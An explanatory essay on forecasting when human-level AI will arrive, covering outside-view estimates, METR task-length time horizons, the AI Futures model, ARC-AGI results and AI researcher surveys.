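The estimates rise because both inputs were growing unusually fast. For instance, Davidson assumed that work on AI was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. After combining the three versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

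Counting trials this way requires forecasting the inputs, and those forecasts can also be wrong. Davidson used two guesses for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The 2023 State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model within a year. The 2024 report marked this as a miss, but spending has since passed that figure. That is at least ten times the lower guess, about a decade before 2036. Using only the higher guess raises the central estimate for computation from 15% to 20%.

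### What the isolated forecaster cannot see

One objection is that the person in isolation never finds out what AI systems can do, so they would give the same answer whether the systems of 2020 could do nearly every human job or none. Davidson accepted this, and thought the omission made his figures for the next few years too high, since the systems of the time were plainly a long way from AGI. If we rule out success before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years are left.

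The method now has the opposite problem. Language models improved enormously between 2020 and 2025, but the simple formula counts those years as five more failures, which lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/369. Forecasters who could see the systems came to expect human-level intelligence sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five.

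Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the method makes little sense when we know what fraction of the work is done. Nobody knows that for AGI, so Davidson's figure of 8% still has some use as a starting point. But the method gives no way to work out how far to adjust that figure for visible progress, and by 2026 the adjustment matters much more than the starting point.

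### Mixing a model with an outside view

A forecaster with a detailed model can allow for its unknown faults without identifying them. The forecaster first judges the chance, w, that the model is broadly right, and then calculates

overall chance = w × model's figure + (1 − w) × figure if the model is wrong

Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of human-level AI by some date, the outside view gives 10%, and w, the weight on the model, is 0.6. The overall chance is 0.48 + 0.04, or 52%. If the model gave 100% instead, the overall chance would be only 64%, and if it gave 0%, the overall chance would still be 4%. To get past these limits, a forecaster needs better reasons to trust the model, not just a more detailed model.

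The weight w is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the same example, the answer is 73% if w is 0.9 and 31% if w is 0.3. The probability of success if the model is wrong is also easy to misjudge. A forecaster may simply use the ordinary outside view, but if the model is wrong because it omits a faster route, the chance of early success is higher than that view implies.

Past failures can be used to correct the weights. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of 64 failures in a row was only 12%, so by 2020 its weight should have fallen to about 7%, and the other two should have risen to 36% and 56%. The combined chance of success by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% under the original equal weights.

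### How errors combine

A model can also go wrong because it multiplies several uncertain figures together. Suppose an estimate of the computation required is the product of three independent factors, and each might be ten times too high or too low. The product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but only if all three errors were at their limits in the same direction. Usually some of them partly cancel. If we measure each uncertainty in orders of magnitude, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

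√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 54

This assumes the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude. If one mistaken belief about the brain affected all three factors, the uncertainty could be close to 1,000-fold after all.

An unknown unknown can be a fourth factor that the forecaster left out. If it is as uncertain as each of the other three, the combined uncertainty rises from 54-fold to 100-fold. If it could shift the estimate 100-fold in either direction, the combined uncertainty rises to about 440-fold, and the missing factor contributes more of it than the other three together.

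The effect on the date depends on how fast the inputs are growing. At the rate Alexander gave for recent years, when effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, a 54-fold error moves the date by less than two years. At the older rate of a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, the same error moves it by nearly 12 years. So during a boom, an unexpected need for more computation is among the less worrying surprises. An unexpected need for a new idea could cause a much longer delay, and growth in computation might not help.

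### The case for expecting delay

Anyone who has managed a project will probably guess that surprises cause delays. People forecast a project by imagining the steps they plan to take, and they underestimate the time even when they know that similar projects ran over. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students finishing a thesis expected to need an average of 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took an average of 56.

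A comment on *Broad Timelines* describes the same thing from the planner's side. Someone may expect a project to take six months, but get only four when they list the steps and add up the times. The other two months are for delays they expect but can't assign to any particular step.

Driverless cars are the usual example in AI. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the following year. Google's sister company Waymo first let the public hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Five years later Waymo was still expanding city by city.

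The early demonstrations covered common situations on the road, and much of the remaining work lay in rare ones. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a requirement that is easy to list in hindsight. Rare problems also take a very long time to find by testing. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a faultless test of 10,000 miles is almost no evidence about whether a car drives as safely as a person.

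This is good evidence that a system can look nearly ready when it is still far from finished, at least if mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about AI in general. Brin's forecast was wrong by years rather than generations, and driving depends on sight and movement, which Moravec's paradox suggests are hard to automate. Many kinds of office work can also accept errors that would be unacceptable on a road.

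Hidden subproblems have a less obvious effect on the date than this example suggests. Davidson tested what happens if AGI needs several independent achievements instead of one, keeping the chance of finishing within the first 100 years the same. With f at 1/300, requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. With so much to do, success in the early decades becomes almost impossible, so more of the probability falls in later years, and many of those early decades had passed by 2020. Knowing only that the set is incomplete doesn't tell us whether one achievement is missing or 90. To expect a delay from now on, we need some reason to think that many of the hidden problems are still unsolved.

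### The case for unexpected shortcuts

Unexpected developments sped up progress on MATH, a set of problems from American high school math contests. When the set was introduced in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. Its creators found that accuracy rose only slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

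That summer the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict the best score in June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13%, and they thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual result was 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Steinhardt discussed the miss in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* He had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper.

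Google got the score of 50% with a model called Minerva. Its developers took a large language model and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They had it write out its working, generated many solutions to each problem, and chose the most common answer. With a single solution to each problem, it would still have scored about 34%. No step was a great discovery, and researchers already knew of most of them in some form, but the forecasters had not foreseen how well the steps would work together.

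They could have allowed for something like this without knowing what it would be. A comment on Steinhardt's review of the contest, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, mentions an earlier language test, Lambada, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. A few cases like that would have justified a much wider range, so an outside view can protect against overlooking shortcuts as well as delays.

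MATH is a famous example because the forecast was so wrong, just as driverless cars are famous for being late. In the same forecasting contest, progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than forecasters expected. High school maths problems have exact answers, which makes them easier to practise and check than most of what people do. The example shows that several modest improvements can close a large gap quickly, but not how often this happens.

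### Whether surprises cancel out

Even if unforeseen obstacles and shortcuts balance, so that a forecaster should keep the same central date, it matters how much the forecaster widens the range around it. The table compares two forecasts with a central estimate of 20 years until human-level AI, one with a range of 10 to 40 years and the other with a range of 4 to 100 years. Each range is given an 80% chance of containing the true date. The figures assume that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

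| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 20 years | 20 years |
| 80% range | 10 to 40 years | 4 to 100 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 0.5% | 13% |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 29% |
| Chance within 40 years | 90% | 71% |
| Average wait | 23 years | 44 years |

Widening the forecast nearly doubles the average wait but also makes arrival within five years about 26 times as likely. Two people could therefore accept the same wide forecast, one describing it as a reason to expect AI later and the other as a reason to prepare for it sooner, and each would be partly right.

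Surprises need not balance out, though, and whether they tend to cause delay depends on how the forecaster made the estimate. If someone has added up the known steps in a plan, the plan probably omits more work than it wrongly includes, so the date should be later. If someone has estimated how much computation one demanding method would need, as Cotra did, other people may find a method that needs less. She underestimated how much algorithms would improve. If the estimate is based on how long similar projects took, those times already include surprises of both kinds, so adding a delay would count delays twice.

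The number of alternative routes also matters, because an obstacle delays human-level AI only if it lies on every route, and one working shortcut is enough to bring the date forward. Suppose the known route has a 50% chance of working by some date. An unlisted obstacle with a 20% chance of blocking it cuts this to 40%. An independent, unlisted route with a 10% chance of working by then raises the total to 46%. But anyone who thinks the known routes all depend on the same undiscovered idea should expect new routes to help much less.

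### Whether ignorance is a reason to expect a late date

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that not knowing how to build human-level intelligence doesn't mean it must be decades away. He wrote that important technologies have very often still seemed decades away five years before they arrived, sometimes even to the people who built them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the experiment in which it did.

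If a technology would feel remote to experts whether it was five years away or 50, the feeling is only weak evidence that it is far off. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that human-level AI is close, and that experts would call it remote 60% of the time if it were close and 90% of the time if it weren't. Hearing them call it remote should then lower our estimate only to 14%.

A reader in a MetaFilter discussion of the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. That exaggerates the record of failed forecasts, but the reader was right that Yudkowsky's examples are a selection. For every inventor like Wright, there may be several who thought their machine was 50 years away and were correct or too hopeful. To learn how often a breakthrough surprises its own field, someone would have to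 collect the technologies that seemed remote at a given time and see what happened to all of them. Yudkowsky's examples still show that such surprises happen, which is all he needs to argue against inferring a late date from ignorance.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because it lets people react without looking foolish, and he doubts that anything will do the same for AI. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. A forum post, *New Article from Oren Etzioni*, replies that this works only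 if the warning comes long before human-level AI does. Nobody knows how long that gap would be, so relying on canaries still requires an estimate of the time remaining, which they were meant to make unnecessary.

### Deliberately broad forecasts

Ord concludes that people should adopt broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the pace of science is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in the summer of 2026, he kept that median and said he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within the next nine months.

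One of Ord's reasons is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that nearly all the others are mistaken. Ord also points out that many of these people are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, is famous for expecting AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task is 2028, yet he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix Kokotajlo's forecast with those of Cotra and Ege Erdil, who expected automation of remote work much later. Mixing the full forecasts is better than averaging their central dates, which could produce a year that none of the three considers especially likely.

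Like Yudkowsky, Ord rejects the idea that uncertainty lets people choose whichever date suits them. A government minister who hears that experts can't rule out 2050 is not entitled to plan as if it were certain. *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* (2026) says that a common mistake is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Late dates deserve attention too. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, so writing the book keeps about 80% of its value. A commenter replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because their work would make more difference if AI came early. The commenter accepts that the forecast should be broad but disagrees with Ord about what to do.

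Two broad forecasts can still give very different odds. Davidson's gave AGI only an 8% chance by 2036, while Ord thinks something comparable is about as likely as not by 2038. Most of the difference is because Davidson deliberately left out visible progress and expert opinion.

A very broad forecast is also hard to prove wrong, as McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was. The best available check is the same forecaster's record on questions with nearer dates, where about one result in five should fall outside a well-judged 80% range. After the surprise over MATH, Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that both results were well inside his range: he had put a 41% chance on a MATH score no higher than the actual one, and a 66% chance on the same outcome for a broader test of knowledge. Two results are too few to prove much, and forecasters can still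 underestimate progress after earlier surprises. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), Cotra admits that by early March her mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete in 2026 looked clearly too conservative.

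## Measuring the gap by the length of tasks AI can do

People who follow AI systems usually judge them by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend, because models soon solve nearly every problem. Researchers then write a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got around this in 2025 by measuring easy and hard tasks in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

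### How METR derives a time horizon

METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to eight hours or more. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step, then tries each task six times.

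The agent usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write it as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

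A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR hires come to each task without background, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

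### Horizons from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

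Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures up to Opus 4.5 may be slightly too high.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of its doubling time range from 89 to about 207 days. Much of the difference depends on the starting year. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but the new estimates made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

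Progress may really have sped up in 2024. Developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a computer can mark and the training strengthens whatever worked. If that explains the faster pace, progress could slow again once developers can no longer multiply their spending on this training so quickly.

Part of the speed may also come from measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found tasks that take people 2 minutes to be nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. The 89-day figure includes some of this easier progress, because GPT-4o, from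 May 2024, had a horizon of only about six minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both had horizons above 30 minutes. From the first to the second, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

### Why the measurements stop at 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Its set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that we therefore can't tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable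 with its current tasks.

Even so, the noisy measurements showed that forecasts of the trend had been too cautious. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She soon found this too conservative, noting in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

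On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR had also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse.

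### Extending the line

Once we choose a target length, the extrapolation is simple:

time left = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time

Suppose human-level AI must be able to do a project that would take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times the current 16 hours, or about 7 doublings, which would take 1.7 years if each doubling takes 89 days and 3.9 years if each takes 207. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the starting point is Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The gap is then 9.3 doublings, which would take 2.3 to 5.3 years at the same rates. Counting from March 2026, the four estimates give dates between late 2027 and the middle of 2031.

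The table shows the same calculation for other targets. The first figure in each cell assumes a doubling every 89 days, and the second assumes a doubling every 207 days.

| Target in human working time | Years from a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Years from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| One year | 1.7 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| Three years | 2.1 to 4.8 | 2.7 to 6.2 |
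| A century | 3.3 to 7.7 | 3.9 to 9.1 |

The target is a judgement, and nobody has a good way to check it. In 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires from three years to one for an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. That change alone brings his date forward by 1.6 doublings, or between five and eleven months. But the target matters little if growth stays exponential. In the table, raising it from a year to a century adds less than four years at either rate. The extrapolation would be much further off if the growth stopped, or if no horizon on tasks of this kind amounted to human-level ability.

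### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, is the best-known forecasting model that starts from METR's trend. It uses the trend to estimate how much effective computation an "automated coder" requires, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project trying to build AGI. Such an AI would be less than human-level, since a company's researchers do many things besides write code.

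The model then adjusts METR's trend for three possibilities. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers may slow, which would delay the coder. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the coder sooner. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last. The argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

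The last assumption can have a large effect. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then even infinitely many doublings take only

total time = d ÷ (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,200 days, or 3.3 years. The evidence for such a speedup is thin. METR found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the argument for a speedup is about what must happen eventually, so it could be right even if the speedup doesn't show up for many more doublings.

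After the automated coder, the model's results depend mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each advance speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives within months in the model. If it improves more slowly, progress dwindles until more computing power arrives. The model's developers say only some of its parameters come from data and the rest are guesses.

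A revision of the model showed how much the guesses matter. The previous version, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 version predicted it three to five years later. Most of the shift came from changing how the model estimates AI's effect on the speed of research before coding is fully automated, and less came from real-world events. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a median of late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. He chose the later date mainly to allow for flaws in the model that he hadn't found.

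In early 2026 they also compared their own predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* with what had happened, and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They thought most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so they grouped these to keep them from dominating the average. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect.

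By November Kokotajlo had changed his mind again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027 after all. The main new evidence was a report by four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Their estimate bears directly on the model's assumption about research speed, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

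In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had already been reporting much the same thing. Kokotajlo moved from later dates to earlier ones within a year, which suggests that his margin of error is wider than any one of his forecasts implies.

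### Clean tasks and real work

Most criticism of the METR trend concerns what its tasks leave out. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, so success has to be unambiguous. The agent never has to work with or against anyone else, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the work. METR itself listed these differences from real work, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

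Witkin also complains that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. But if everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice too long and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. He could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

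On software, METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software but doubles just as fast, that work is 6.6 doublings behind. That is 1.6 years if each doubling takes 89 days, or 3.8 years if it takes 207.

The best test is work that people wanted done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

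| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through each pair, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. Both figures are far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview in March. The horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates. At that pace, it would take about four years, or 9.8 doublings, to grow from 2.2 hours to a working year.

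In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' data. He says that real work is falling further behind the forecasts every month, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend implied. The same two curves support this, since their 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. But two points per curve are a poor basis for estimating a horizon so far outside the measured task lengths, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. Naam is probably right that METR's figures overstate what agents can do at work today, but it is less certain that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend.

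Models also perform worse in other workplaces than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Whether succeeding half the time is enough

METR uses the 50% horizon because the middle of the curve is the easiest part to measure. It still seems a strange measure of human-level ability, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job for long. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% imply that b is about 0.85. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates, because measuring them would need many more very short tasks and a few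 broken tasks could spoil the result.

There are two reasons to think the 50% figure is less bad than it sounds. First, an agent that succeeds half the time is more reliable on some tasks than on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks were which could rely on it for the first third. Second, people also fail. METR's task lengths exclude the attempts its professionals gave up or got wrong, and ErnestScribbler found that counting these raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

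METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar so far. If so, requiring 99% reliability delays when AI reaches a given horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. Getting from four minutes to 2,000 hours would take nearly 15 doublings, or between 3.6 and 8.4 years. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that the rates always match.

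### What long tasks might require

In METR's sense, a long task has parts that depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. So a longer horizon reflects more than the ability to keep working for longer. Moving from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours already required models to plan and correct mistakes, which early models did badly, and the trend in horizon length continued.

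A year of work may require abilities that no eight-hour task tests. An employee learns how the organisation works, remembers why colleagues rejected an idea months earlier, and sometimes realises that the project has the wrong goal. Kokotajlo takes both continual learning and models' need for large amounts of data seriously as possible obstacles. But he doubts that AI must overcome either one before it can dramatically speed up AI research.

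METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

Agents also fell behind people as budgets grew in an experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, though they were good value for small improvements. The experiment used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail, and looked for the budget above which people make progress more cheaply than an agent. For six models, this ranged from $0 to $3,300.

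We could settle the matter by giving agents year-long tasks, but someone would first have to pay skilled people, preferably several per task, to spend a year doing them. The models would be a year out of date by the time the people finished.

### AGI as a percentage

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different measure in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and score AI systems on ten abilities taken from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

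The score covers far more than software, and it shows where the gaps are. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which is the continual learning problem again. The score is a much weaker measure of the remaining distance, because past gains may not continue. GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in 29 months, and at that rate the other 43 points would take until early 2029. But GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so further progress there can't raise the score. If the remaining points depend on memory, and improving memory takes a new idea, the score could climb to 90% and stay there for years. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

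The equal weights are also a choice. Counting memory twice as much as hearing would give a different percentage from the same results, and neither percentage measures how much work is left.

### ARC-AGI and what a solved test shows

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Chollet wanted to test the ability to learn something new from very little evidence, using puzzles that a model could not solve by relying on memorised training data.

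Language models did very badly on the first ARC-AGI test for about five years. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, followed in March 2025, and within about a year the best systems went from solving a few per cent of it to solving most of it. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while the best models scored less than 1%. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% that September with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

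Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the number of solved tests matters less than how hard it is to write the next one. Each new test has also been solved sooner than the last, after five years, then about one, then perhaps six months. Progress may be speeding up, but developers also now target each new test as soon as it appears, and a test solved in six months may have been closer to the models' abilities than its designers believed.

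A saturated test gives only a lower limit on ability. When a model solves every task in a set, METR's curve fits equally well whether the model's time horizon is just beyond the longest task or a thousand times beyond it. A score of 98% on a set of puzzles likewise doesn't show how much harder the puzzles could get before the model failed. Such results do show that the model now has whatever ability the test required, which is useful to know if critics had called that ability the main obstacle.

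Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a new system has reached human level, and that a human-level system would always pass a particular test, while a system well short of that level would pass 90% of the time. A pass raises our estimate only to about 22%, but a failure lowers it to zero. Models no longer fail the tests they mastered long ago, so most of the remaining evidence has to come from work like the evaluations that METR's staff rejected.

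## Why surveys and forecasters disagree

People who have seen the same charts give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. Some disagree about the future, while others are answering different questions. Surveys help separate these two causes because researchers can randomly split one group in half, word the question differently for each half, and measure how much the answers differ.

### Every task or every occupation

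The largest surveys that do this come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at six leading venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

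The combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of doing all tasks by 2047, but not of doing all occupations until 2116. This gap is very odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The survey assigned questions at random, so the gap is far too large to come from differences between the people who answered each question.

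The same contrast appears in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to the forum post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. AI Impacts took a fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Those dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

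| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap was smaller in 2024 than in any earlier survey, but it was still longer than most careers.

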